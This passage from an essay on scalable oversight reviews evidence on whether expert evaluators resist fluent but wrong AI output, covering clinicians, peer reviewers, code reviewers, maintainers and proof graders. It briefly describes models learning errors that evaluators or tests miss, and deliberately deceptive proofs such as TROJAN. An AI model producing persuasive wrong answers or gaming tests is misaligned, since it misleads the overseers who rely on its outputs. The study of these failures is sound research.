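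The passages from before and after fine-tuning are not perfectly matched, because the earlier ones came from three models and covered 50 authors, while the later ones came from one model and covered 30. But for 24 of those same 30 authors, the AI's share of choices on writing quality rose after fine-tuning. That count combines experts and general readers, and general readers made seven-eighths of the judgements on the fine-tuned passages, so it is weak evidence about the experts alone.

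The gap between expert and general readers shrank even though the models never trained on readers' votes. A developer who bought expert labels because of a gap measured only before training could be paying for an advantage that had mostly disappeared. Experts in this study earned $7.50 for each comparison of writing quality and $10 for each comparison of style, more than the $5 per label that a tenfold saving would pay for.

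### When every adult has practice

Most adults have a lifetime of practice in judging everyday situations. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's arguments could still sway these judgments. They took 100 multiple-choice questions about social situations and general common sense, each with the accepted answer and one wrong answer. GPT-4o wrote one argument for and one against each answer. People recruited through Prolific then gave 3,000 ratings of how plausible the answers were, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely).

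One question was where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the accepted answer was the bedroom. GPT-4o's argument against this answer was that the bedroom is a communal space in many households, a claim most people could reject from experience.

The table compares the average ratings with those that other people had given in an earlier study without any arguments.

| Argument shown | Social questions: accepted answer | Social questions: wrong answer | General questions: accepted answer | General questions: wrong answer |
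|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.10 | 2.34 | 4.35 | 2.41 |
| For the answer | 3.84 | 2.81 | 3.91 | 2.86 |
| Against the answer | 2.72 | 1.85 | 3.28 | 1.96 |
| Both | 3.36 | 2.39 | 3.70 | 2.24 |

Arguments in favour raised the ratings of wrong answers by nearly half a point, and arguments against lowered the ratings of accepted answers by more than a point. If a model defended the wrong answer to a social question and attacked the accepted one, the wrong answer would be rated slightly higher on average, at 2.81 compared with 2.72. Nobody in the study compared the two answers side by side, and the result might have been different if they had. Longer arguments had little more effect than shorter ones.

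People rated accepted answers lower when shown arguments for them. Palta and colleagues suggest that people become suspicious when someone argues that an obvious fact is merely plausible. Showing arguments on both sides didn't restore the original ratings, and it left a narrower gap between accepted and wrong answers than showing no arguments.

These questions seldom have answers that are simply true or false. A glass might bounce, for example, if it fell on a rubber mat. People who changed their ratings may have thought of circumstances they had overlooked, so the changes are weaker evidence of error than a doctor's approval of a wrong dose would be. The study also had no separate group of experts. It does show that a model's arguments can sway judges who are familiar with the subject.

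Knowing the answer in advance may offer more protection. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked people without specialist knowledge to judge answers from GPT-4, and told them the model was usually but not always right. In one experiment, participants researched the answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. Research can therefore entrench a non-expert's mistake if she mainly looks for support for the answer. Liu and colleagues did get better labels from annotators who had a search engine, but those annotators also had written guidance and other tools.

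In another experiment, 192 participants answered difficult questions with the model's help, and half of them first read arguments for both possible answers. Reading the arguments made that half more accurate when the model was wrong but gave them no overall advantage.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022), in which people working with a model did better than either people or the model alone. On factual questions, participants who continued the conversation beyond one exchange were less likely to answer correctly. Participants could have achieved much of their success by answering when they knew the answer and otherwise trusting the model. An expert's main advantage may likewise be that she knows things the model gets wrong. That advantage will shrink as models learn more, unless she can also find errors in answers she didn't already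 know.

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The experts were the persuaders, so the results don't show whether experts are harder to persuade about their own subjects. Better evidence on that comes from clinicians who receive wrong AI advice, and from programmers and mathematicians who check AI-written work.

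## Experiments that give clinicians wrong AI advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. It was first described in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning. To measure it in medicine, researchers give clinicians cases with known diagnoses, along with advice that is sometimes deliberately wrong. The more the clinicians' accuracy falls when the advice is wrong, the more vulnerable they are to the bias.

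Clinicians with more practice in a task usually resist wrong advice better than those with less, but even specialists accept a lot of it. In one large experiment, radiologists accepted about half of the wrong diagnoses they saw.

An expert who labels model outputs is in a similar position, because she has to decide whether to approve a confident answer that may be wrong. But a clinician in these experiments decides a case, usually with one recommendation, while a labeller compares two answers and may notice a mistake in one because the other contradicts it. Researchers also made the wrong advice plausible themselves, whereas a model trained on labellers' approval could learn to produce mistakes that are harder to catch. On the other hand, most of the advice in these experiments is right, and the researchers often describe its source as reliable, so the clinicians have more reason to defer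 to it than someone hired to find errors would.

### Accepting or rejecting a diagnosis

In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) asked 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine to diagnose eight chest X-rays. The second group often looks at chest X-rays but has less training in reading them. Every case came with a list of findings and a suggested diagnosis. Each participant received six correct diagnoses and two wrong ones. Human experts prepared all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

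Participants could accept the diagnosis or reject it and give their own. Gaube and colleagues counted any rejection of a wrong diagnosis as correct, even if the participant's alternative was wrong too. The score can therefore overstate diagnostic skill, but it gives the false positive rate a developer would want to know, which is how often participants accepted a wrong diagnosis.

Among the radiologists, 28% accepted both wrong diagnoses, 28% rejected both, and 44% accepted one. Their false positive rate was therefore about 50%. The same calculation gives 62% for the other physicians.

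The radiologists were also better at recognising correct advice. Gaube and colleagues report that radiologists did 40% better with correct advice than with wrong advice, and the other physicians 38% better. If these are percentage points, as the rest of the results suggest, the radiologists accepted about 90% of the correct diagnoses and the others about 75%. If half the diagnoses had been wrong, wrong ones would have made up 35% of those the radiologists accepted and 45% of those the others accepted.

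That is a real advantage, but much smaller than in the earlier invented example, where the expert accepted 10% of wrong answers and the crowdworker 40%. The comparison is a little unfair to the radiologists, because six of their colleagues had checked that the wrong diagnoses were plausible, while some of a model's ordinary mistakes are implausible. The radiologists also had little reason to take their time, since the researchers told participants to expect the study to take 10 to 15 minutes and paid them with entry in a raffle.

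The radiologists rated the advice lower when they thought an AI system had produced it, but they followed it just as often. An expert who says she is sceptical of language models may therefore approve as many wrong outputs as anyone else.

Wrong advice caused many errors on two cases that tested known blind spots, such as the area behind the heart and the tops of the lungs. If radiologists share these blind spots, the resulting errors are systematic, and hiring more radiologists won't correct them.

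Gaube and colleagues also conclude that some physicians are consistently easy to mislead, but two wrong cases per person are too few to show this. If every radiologist had the same 50% chance of accepting each wrong diagnosis, a quarter would accept both and a quarter would reject both by luck, which is close to what happened. To find out which experts are hard to mislead, a developer would have to test each one on many more planted errors.

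### What more experience changes

Less experienced clinicians tend to gain the most from good AI advice. Tschandl and colleagues (2020) studied clinicians who diagnosed skin cancer with AI support. *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis*, a review, says that clinicians with this support were more accurate than either clinicians or the AI alone, and *Man, Machine, or Both?* reports that the less experienced clinicians gained most. *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* reports the same pattern among 41 clinicians using a newer AI system. Accuracy rose by 17% for the least competent group, 12% for the middle group and 6% for the most competent.

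People who start with lower accuracy have more room to improve, but they may also follow advice more readily, which would reduce their accuracy when the advice is wrong. Gaube and colleagues raise this concern, citing a study by Tschandl and colleagues.

A mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) supports it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes how 27 radiologists assigned each of 50 mammograms to a BI-RADS category, which expresses how suspicious the image looks. For each one, they saw a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. With correct suggestions, radiologists at all three levels of experience were right about 80% of the time. With wrong ones, the inexperienced radiologists were right 20% of the time, and even the very experienced were right only 46%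 of the time.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) in 20 brain scans, once with AI markings and once without. Some of the markings pointed to harmless features. These led the inexperienced readers to call far fewer scans unremarkable, but made no difference to the very experienced ones. With only nine readers split into three experience levels, one unusually careful person could account for much of that result.

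The most complete figures come from Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*. In Sweden, 259 medical students and primary care physicians looked at 21 photographs of eardrums for 30 seconds each and judged whether each ear was normal, had fluid behind the eardrum or had an acute infection. They then saw the same photographs in a new order, with probabilities that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had made up these probabilities, which pointed to the wrong diagnosis for three of the photographs.

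The table summarizes the four experiments. The chest X-ray figures are the estimates worked out above, and the brain scan figures are the share of scans that readers rated as unremarkable. The eardrum study has two figures for accuracy without advice, the first for the 18 photographs that later came with correct advice and the second for the three that came with wrong advice.

| Task | Judges | No advice | Correct advice | Wrong advice |
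|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Internal and emergency physicians | – | 75% | 38% |
| Chest X-rays | Radiologists | – | 90% | 50% |
| Mammograms | Inexperienced | – | 80% | 20% |
| Mammograms | Moderately experienced | – | 81% | 25% |
| Mammograms | Very experienced | – | 82% | 46% |
| Brain scans | Inexperienced | 63% | – | 23% |
| Brain scans | Moderately experienced | 60% | – | 47% |
| Brain scans | Very experienced | 63% | – | 63% |
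| Eardrums | Medical students | 69% / 35% | 83% | 17% |
| Eardrums | Up to 5 years of work | 64% / 40% | 81% | 24% |
| Eardrums | 6 to 10 years | 67% / 42% | 83% | 27% |
| Eardrums | 11 years or more | 71% / 56% | 87% | 36% |

The accuracy gap between correct and wrong advice can overstate the harm from wrong advice. Across all participants in the eardrum study, accuracy was 83% with correct advice and 25% with wrong advice, a gap of 58 points. Of those, 26 points arose because the three photographs with wrong advice were harder to begin with, 16 because correct advice raised accuracy on the other photographs, and only 16 because wrong advice lowered accuracy on these three. The mammogram and X-ray experiments had no readings without advice, so nobody can divide their gaps this way.

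Hedman and colleagues also counted how often people changed their minds. When the supposed AI contradicted a correct first diagnosis, participants ended up with a wrong one 54% of the time. When it contradicted a wrong first diagnosis, they ended up with the correct one 51% of the time. The advice evidently influenced them, but they were no more likely to follow it when it was right. Some of the changes were inconsistency, since participants gave up a correct diagnosis 9% of the time even when the advice agreed with it.

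A developer could have used judges' confidence ratings to identify difficult photographs, but not to tell that wrong advice had made the judgements worse. On the three photographs with wrong advice, average confidence was low, at 3.2 on a six-point scale, both before and after the advice reduced accuracy.

### Starting accuracy and the loss from wrong advice

An expert can have either or both of two advantages over a less experienced judge. She may have a higher starting accuracy, which is how often she is right without advice, and she may lose less accuracy when the advice is wrong.

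In the brain-scan experiment, the three groups of readers performed almost equally at the start, so an ordinary test would have given a developer no reason to pay more for the most experienced readers. But false markings lowered the inexperienced readers' scores by 40 points and did not lower the very experienced readers' scores.

The eardrum study found nearly the reverse. On the three photographs with wrong advice, the most experienced physicians started 21 points ahead of the students. The physicians then lost 20 points and the students lost 18, so the physicians stayed well ahead only because they had started ahead.

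Measuring the loss in percentage points makes people who start low look less affected, since someone who is right 35% of the time can lose at most 35 points. The students lost about half of their starting accuracy, and the most experienced physicians lost about a third. Hedman and colleagues conclude that the less experienced were more often misled. They may be right, but the most experienced group had only 34 people, who each saw three misleading photographs.

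The proposal to hire experts depends most on how much accuracy judges lose when they see a convincing wrong answer, because its central claim is that experts are harder to mislead. Starting accuracy still matters, since a preference label records only the judge's final choice. If a persuasive wrong answer lowers an expert's accuracy from 90% to 70% and a crowdworker's from 60% to 50%, the expert is still right more often. But training will tend to produce the answers that mislead the expert most. If those answers lower her accuracy by 50 points and the crowdworker's by 20, both are right 40% of the time.

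Degrees and exams are mostly evidence of how accurate someone is before seeing AI advice. A developer who hires on this basis could end up with knowledgeable experts who still defer to a fluent answer.

In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) analysed how 140 radiologists judged chest X-rays with and without a real AI system's predictions, across 324 patient cases and 15 types of finding. Years of experience, specialisation in chest radiology and familiarity with AI tools all failed to predict how much the AI helped or harmed a radiologist. Accuracy without AI didn't predict it reliably either.

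However, Yu and colleagues measured the average effect of all the AI's predictions, few of which were badly wrong. On a scale from 0 to 100, the AI's prediction was within 20 points of the truth in about 176,000 judgements and more than 80 points off in only 371. The accurate predictions reduced the radiologists' error by 0.7 points on average, while the very inaccurate ones increased it by 17. So experienced radiologists could have resisted the worst errors much better than their colleagues without noticeably changing the average. The AI also gave only probabilities, without any argument that might have persuaded the radiologists.

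Radiologists who made smaller errors on their own did usually make smaller errors with AI too. So experts who are accurate on their own are worth paying for when most of the outputs are ordinary, even if their accuracy doesn't predict how they will respond to the most misleading ones.

A developer who tests experts before hiring them should use one set of questions to measure what an expert knows and another to measure how easily wrong answers mislead her. When Yu and colleagues measured radiologists' starting accuracy and the AI's effect on the same cases, AI appeared to help weak radiologists most, but this pattern disappeared when they used separate cases. The false pattern arises because a radiologist who has an unlucky run without AI will probably do better the next time, whether or not the AI helps.

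### Wrong advice in fluent prose

A language model can give reasons for its advice, which could persuade a doctor more than a marking on a scan or a suggested category alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites Umerenkov and colleagues, who found that model-written explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, although the explanations contained a fair number of errors. It also cites Jabbour and colleagues, who found that biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and that visual explanations of the AI's reasoning didn't solve the problem.

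Even physicians trained in the weaknesses of language models follow the models' mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan of 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from GPT-4o. One group received the model's original recommendations, while the other received recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases.

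Reviewers who didn't know which group a physician was in scored both the diagnosis and the reasoning. The group with the original recommendations averaged 84.9%, and the group with the planted errors 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points across all six cases, only three of which contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points on the cases that contained them. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the loss was probably larger among those who read the wrong recommendations.

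The trial had no group without AI, and it didn't compare specialists with anyone else. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* compares levels of training, but only among radiology residents, who are doctors still learning the specialty. They assessed breast-imaging cases with a language model's estimate of the cancer risk, which was sometimes deliberately wrong. The residents chose the right next step for the patient 84% of the time with correct estimates and 67% with wrong ones. Wrong estimates made early-stage residents much less accurate in reading the images, but advanced residents' accuracy barely changed.

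Lay people seem to accept most medical answers, even inaccurate ones. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3 answer patients' questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer them. Four physicians graded the AI answers for accuracy. The researchers then showed 96 lay people a mixture of AI and doctors' answers without saying who had written them. The lay people called 95% of the high-accuracy AI answers valid, 87% of the low-accuracy ones, and 81% of the doctors'. They also said they would be about as likely to follow the low-accuracy advice as the doctors'.

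The 87% may slightly overstate how badly the lay people did, because an answer could count as low-accuracy if the physicians mostly marked it "maybe". The physicians may also have been too harsh, because those who knew which answers came from AI rated them well below the doctors' answers, while six others who didn't know the source found no significant difference. A developer who wants experts to compare a model's answer with a human's should therefore hide the source of each answer.

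Shekar and colleagues treated the physicians' grades as correct, so their study can't show whether physicians would have caught the errors. The best evidence on that is a study of almost 800 people that Xu and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. Lay people, medical students and primary care physicians diagnosed skin conditions with an AI tool that explained its reasoning in plain language. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead author's university, reports that the explanations raised lay people's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. The physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI argued convincingly for a wrong diagnosis. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced physicians did.

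This result is the strongest clinical support for hiring experts, because experts and lay people were given the same fluent explanations and only the lay people lost much accuracy. It also suggests that practice matters more than subject knowledge, since the students had the knowledge but little practice. The physicians weren't dermatologists, so a developer might not need the most expensive specialists.

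But physicians deferred to the AI noticeably more when they saw its answer before making their own diagnosis, especially when the answer came with an explanation. Gaube and colleagues similarly note that when doctors read X-rays, a diagnosis on the screen may lead them to look for signs that confirm it. Gaube and colleagues add that in ordinary practice, doctors usually review a case themselves before asking a colleague.

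Preference labelling normally puts experts in the weaker position, because they read the model's answers before working out their own. A developer could ask them to write down an answer first. The mathematician who remembers that |x| has a corner could do this in seconds for the question about smooth curves, but working out a treatment plan could take longer than reading two, which would raise the price of each label. Answering first isn't a complete defence either, because the physicians in the eardrum study had diagnosed every photograph on their own only minutes before the wrong advice swayed them.

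Experts might also do better with a warning about the particular answer in front of them. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested 72 AI-trained physicians on six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on its average accuracy rating from three other language models. That group scored 7.6 points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Such warnings would cost far less than a second expert, but they would be least useful for mistakes that the other models also rate as accurate.

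## Expert checking of AI-written code, proofs and research

Most of the clinicians in these experiments had seconds or minutes for each case. Specialists who review papers and programs often take an hour or two, yet they still miss many serious errors in their own fields. Code and mathematics have one advantage over medicine because a computer can do some of the checking and catch certain errors every time.

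### Journal reviewers and planted errors

Before a scientific journal publishes a paper, its editors usually ask other researchers to look for flaws. In 1998, Godlee and colleagues tested such reviewers by adding eight weaknesses to a paper that a medical journal had accepted and sending it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who returned a report commented on two of the eight weaknesses on average. They did no better when Godlee's team hid the authors' names or asked reviewers to sign their reports.

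*Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) describes a larger trial with about 600 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. The researchers put nine major and five minor errors into each of three published papers. The papers covered ways of organising clinical work, such as keeping medical records, so reviewers from any branch of medicine could judge them.

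In *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008), by Schroter, Black and colleagues, reviewers found on average 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. They probably weren't rushing, since *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a later meta-analysis, gives an average of nearly two hours per review.

A reviewer can reach the right verdict without finding every error. Schroter and colleagues thought the papers were so poor that reviewers should recommend rejection. For the first paper, 70% of the reviewers who stayed in the trial recommended rejection, as did 58% of those who later dropped out. So roughly a third did not recommend rejecting a paper with nine major errors, although some of them may have asked for extensive changes. The reviewers were unpaid and knew they were in a study, and some may have stopped looking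 once they had found enough errors to justify rejecting the paper.

A model's wrong answer may contain only one serious error, such as step six of the false proof about smooth curves. Suppose a reviewer has a 29% chance of finding each error, independently of the others. She will miss all nine errors in a bad paper less than 5% of the time, but she will miss a single error 71% of the time. A developer would need seven such reviewers for a 90% chance that at least one finds it. Their reviews would cost about $1,600 at the $125 an hour assumed earlier.

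Real reviewers probably tend to miss the same errors. They most often found biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigns people to treatments, and were particularly poor at finding errors concerning the study's context. If reviewers share that weakness, a seventh reviewer adds much less than the calculation suggests.

The trial also tested whether training helps. After the first paper, some reviewers attended a one-day workshop and others worked through a self-study package. They reviewed the second paper two to three months later and the third about six months after that.

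| Reviewers | Major errors found, second paper | Major errors found, third paper | Recommended rejecting the second paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 2.13 | 2.71 | 76% |
| Workshop | 2.96 | 3.18 | 84% |
| Self-study | 3.14 | 3.37 | 92% |

Training helped reviewers find about one more error in the second paper, but by the third, the difference was no longer statistically significant after adjustment. Trained reviewers also recommended rejection more often, but every paper deserved rejection, so we can't tell from this trial whether they would also have recommended rejecting more good papers. Schroter and colleagues cite earlier research that linked extended training in epidemiology and statistics with better reviewing, but a developer probably can't turn a generalist into an expert evaluator in a day.

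### Programmers and planted bugs

OpenAI ran a similar test on code, reported in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024). It paid contractors to put subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written, and had other contractors review the programs. The reviewers came from the same pool as the people who labelled ChatGPT's training data, and had a median of five years' Python experience. They could run the code and look things up, and typically took about 50 minutes per program.

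The researchers compared the contractors with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained with RLHF to write criticisms of code. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than they did. OpenAI explains in its announcement that the person who had planted a bug compared the criticisms, so she could easily tell which ones had found it.

The researchers thought the contractors' main weakness was that they wrote short reviews. The second was that some lacked knowledge a program required, such as familiarity with a particular Python library. The contractors could decline any program but declined only 4%, typically because the task was broken or not in English. This is more evidence that a developer can't rely on judges to skip what they aren't qualified to judge.

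In one example from the paper, a user asks ChatGPT for a function that opens files only if they are inside the folder "/safedir". ChatGPT's program checks whether the file's full path starts with "/safedir". That looks right, and it blocks files such as "/etc/passwd". But it would also open "/safedir_private/salaries.txt", which is in a different folder whose name begins with the same letters. CriticGPT pointed out the flaw. A programmer who reviews code for security would probably recognise this mistake, but someone who has spent five years analysing data in Python might not.

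The contractors would probably have done better on ordinary mistakes. Those who planted the bugs had to check that an AI critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts, which also made the bugs harder for people to find. McAleese and colleagues say that some people could surely outperform their models, but their contractors were representative of the people OpenAI used, and that may be the more relevant comparison for a developer.

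A fifty-minute review at $125 an hour costs $104, five times the earlier estimate for judging a short program. At that price, $100,000 buys 960 reviews instead of 4,800 labels. Writing a full review takes longer than picking the better of two programs, so a careful label probably costs between the two estimates.

Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more complete reviews than contractors working alone, and reported fewer imaginary bugs than CriticGPT alone. This supports the earlier suggestion that developers try giving their existing judges better tools before replacing them.

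CriticGPT also found problems in ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which didn't involve code. When it reported a problem, contractors who read the criticism agreed 24% of the time that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without any criticism to read, a second contractor rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time. CriticGPT may not account for the whole difference, because the 24% covers only answers in which it had reported a problem, and contractors may have accepted some imaginary problems, much as clinicians accept wrong advice.

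McAleese and colleagues warn that an AI critic can remove some human biases from the labels while adding consistent new ones. If every judge reads the same critic's comments, errors that would have varied between judges can become systematic. They also assumed that finding more bugs would lead to better-trained models, because testing this directly was too expensive.

OpenAI has since described CriticGPT as a tool for simpler tasks that wasn't suitable for practical use. OpenAI's later reviewer can read all of a project's files and run the code. Developers still have to choose between catching more real bugs and raising fewer false alarms, although newer models do better at both.

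### Patches that pass the tests

When researchers plant errors, they know what evaluators should find, but models make different mistakes from the ones people invent. Software maintainers, who decide which changes go into a shared program, are well placed to judge the mistakes a model makes on its own.

In an experiment reported in March 2026, four maintainers of three open-source Python projects reviewed AI-written changes meant to fix real problems. Of these changes, 265 had passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of programming ability. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written a change, and judged it as they would in their normal work, except that they ignored whether it included its own tests.

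The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. The researchers divided each model's approval rate by this baseline, so a rate of 34% would become an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests.

Some of those changes didn't fix the problem, and others broke another part of the program. But the maintainers rejected many for poor quality, such as wordy code that didn't follow the project's conventions. The experiment therefore shows that experts apply standards that the tests leave out, not that half of the programs were wrong. A developer has to decide whether to pay for those standards. An expert's choice alone gives a reward model no direct information about whether she rejected a program because of a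 bug or because of its style.

The models also had only one attempt at each problem, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a maintainer comments on it. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may well do better.

### Grading proofs

Automatic tests are less useful for proofs written in ordinary language. A program can check a model's final number, but the reasoning may be wrong even when the number is right, and many proof problems have no numerical answer.

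*Proof or Bluff?* (2025) evaluated 11 models' full written solutions to problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students. It concluded that the models' ability to write rigorous proofs was severely limited. Some of the same models had done well in contests that check only the final answer, so a developer who rewarded final answers alone could easily have overestimated their reasoning.

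Models have since become much better at competition mathematics, but this does not show that they can check proofs. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) note in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* that checking still relies mainly on experts, who have to assess every claim in a long chain of reasoning, and that this is expensive on a large scale. They had experts grade candidate solutions to the 2025 USAMO and used these grades to test AI graders.

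They also built TROJAN, which produces deceptive proofs by having a model repeatedly criticise its own work. If each round removes a flaw that a reader might notice, the proofs should become more persuasive without becoming correct. A developer could use such proofs to test mathematicians before hiring them, because one who catches the errors is more likely to be worth her fee than one who has only marked ordinary students' work.

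Expert grades can also train an automatic grader. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) contains more than 5,000 AI-written proofs graded by people. The researchers used this data to train an 8-billion-parameter model to judge whether proofs are correct. It matched Gemini 2.5 Pro at this task and came close to GPT-5, both leading models at the time.

At the earlier estimate of $41.67 for a one-page proof, 5,000 grades would cost about $208,000. That is expensive, but the resulting grader can check any number of proofs for the price of the computing. It could also reject both proofs of a claim if both are bad, which an ordinary preference label can't do. However, matching another AI grader doesn't show that it can resist proofs written to deceive it.

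Olympiad problems are easier for human graders too, because the solutions are known. A grader who knows where the difficulty lies can go straight to that step. A grader checking a new research claim may have to work out for herself whether it is true.

### Research judged by the people who know the question best

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) chose judges who had spent months on the exact question they were judging. They worked with the researchers behind two unpublished papers under submission to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The team gave each paper's research question to an AI agent built on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and further credit for running experiments. Researchers from the original papers then reviewed what the agent had written.

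The agents searched the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired software problems without human help. But the reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One paper was about detecting inputs unlike a model's training data. The agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, a reviewer of that paper, called this "a huge leap". A second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had similar problems.

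This is weaker support for expert evaluators than it sounds, because the experts had an easy task. Both papers were so dense and heavily hedged that the reviewers struggled to work out what the agents had done, and nobody had trained the agents to win these reviewers' approval. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. The sample contained no good papers, so we can't tell whether the reviewers would have approved one.

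The agents sent their drafts to several AI reviewers. One recommended accepting early versions, while the agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. It raised many of the same objections as the human experts, but listed the fatal ones among numerous minor complaints, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. The experts were better at judging which flaws mattered most. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the AI reviewer saw only bad papers, so it might reject good ones too.

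The experiment covered only two papers because the experts' reviews took days. At two working days per paper and $125 an hour, each verdict would cost $2,000. A developer could afford this for an occasional check, but not for the thousands of labels needed to train a reward model.

Ordinary peer review is cheaper but easier to game. Kirgis and colleagues object that a developer can submit many AI-written papers and report only the successes. In one project they describe, reviewers for a 2025 workshop scored one of the three AI-written papers submitted above the acceptance threshold.

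### When experts disagree

A verdict on research can depend heavily on which expert the developer asks. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers independently. Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had repeated the process.

Those two figures are consistent if the conference accepts about a quarter of its papers. Two committees that each accepted a random quarter would disagree on 37.5% of decisions, so the real committees disagreed only a third less often than they would have by chance. That is about 0.33 on the scale used for the literary readers, compared with 0.41 for the creative writing experts before fine-tuning.

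Reviewers at such conferences aren't always experts in the paper's subject, and they judge importance and originality as well as correctness. The maintainers were experts in their own projects, but they too would have rejected about a third of the changes that those projects had accepted. They may have rejected some of these because they couldn't run the usual automatic checks. Maintainers also seem to differ on finishing touches, since they rated around 85% of the accepted changes as at least four-fifths of the way to acceptable.

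Clear evidence of an error can reduce disagreement among evaluators. McAleese and colleagues found that contractors agreed more about the quality of criticisms when they had a description of the bug. Without one, their labels were noisier, and critic models trained on those labels did worse.

In code and mathematics, an expert can often supply this evidence herself. A programmer who rejects the "/safedir" function can give the path that gets past it, and anyone can run the function to confirm this. A mathematician who rejects the false proof can point to step six and the curves √(x² + 1/n). Finding that error may take an hour, but another mathematician can check it in a minute. Developers could therefore ask experts to write down the error behind each rejection. An approval is harder to confirm, because a second expert would have to repeat the whole search for errors.

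Medicine offers fewer ways to settle a disagreement. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) examines physicians' differing grades in HealthBench, a 2025 test of language models on health questions. Two competent doctors may prefer different answers because they weigh side effects differently or have different patients in mind. A computer can check a dose against a reference table, but it can't run a treatment plan to see whether the patient recovers. A vote among doctors may be the best available standard, but it measures professional opinion and can repeat a mistake that most doctors share.

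One expert label per pair can still be enough for training, because a reward model averages over many pairs. Relying on one label is much riskier for the questions a developer uses to test judges or models. Under the assumptions used earlier for annotators, if two experts disagree a quarter of the time, each is right about 85% of the time. If the developer treats one expert's answers as the truth, about 15% of the answer key will be wrong. Using the majority answer of three experts reduces this to about 6%, at three times the price.

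### What tests and proof checkers can replace

An expert who can describe an error precisely can often write a test for it. A test that tries the path "/safedir_private/salaries.txt" will catch any program that opens that file, however tidy the code or confident the explanation. This reduces q, the chance that the error passes, to zero, so searching through more programs won't find one that passes with this error.

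Tests can also save a lot of money because they are reusable. An expert would need more than 13 hours to review sixteen programs for one prompt at 50 minutes each, which would cost about $1,670. Two hours of her time writing good tests would cost $250, and the tests could check all sixteen programs, as well as any the model writes for the same prompt later in training.

However, tests never detect errors that nobody thought to test for, a systematic weakness like that of Ben, the expert with one weak topic. Training a model against a fixed set of tests can therefore push it towards errors that the tests miss, as it did with Wen and colleagues' two-test reward. Even a large set can miss errors, as the maintainers found.

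A more basic problem is a wrong specification, where the tests check for the wrong behaviour. Suppose a hospital asks for a program that lists patients overdue for a blood test, and the person who writes the tests assumes that "overdue" means more than twelve months since the last one. If the hospital meant six months, a program can pass every test and still leave out hundreds of patients. A nurse who uses such lists might notice the mistake even if a better programmer didn't.

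For mathematics, a proof checker can be stricter than any set of tests. In Lean, one of the best known, people write both a claim and its proof in a language that a computer can check. A small program called the kernel then checks every step against fixed rules of logic. The false proof about smooth curves would fail at step six. Because the claim itself is false, no version of the proof would be accepted, however many a model tried, unless the checker had a bug or someone had added a false assumption.

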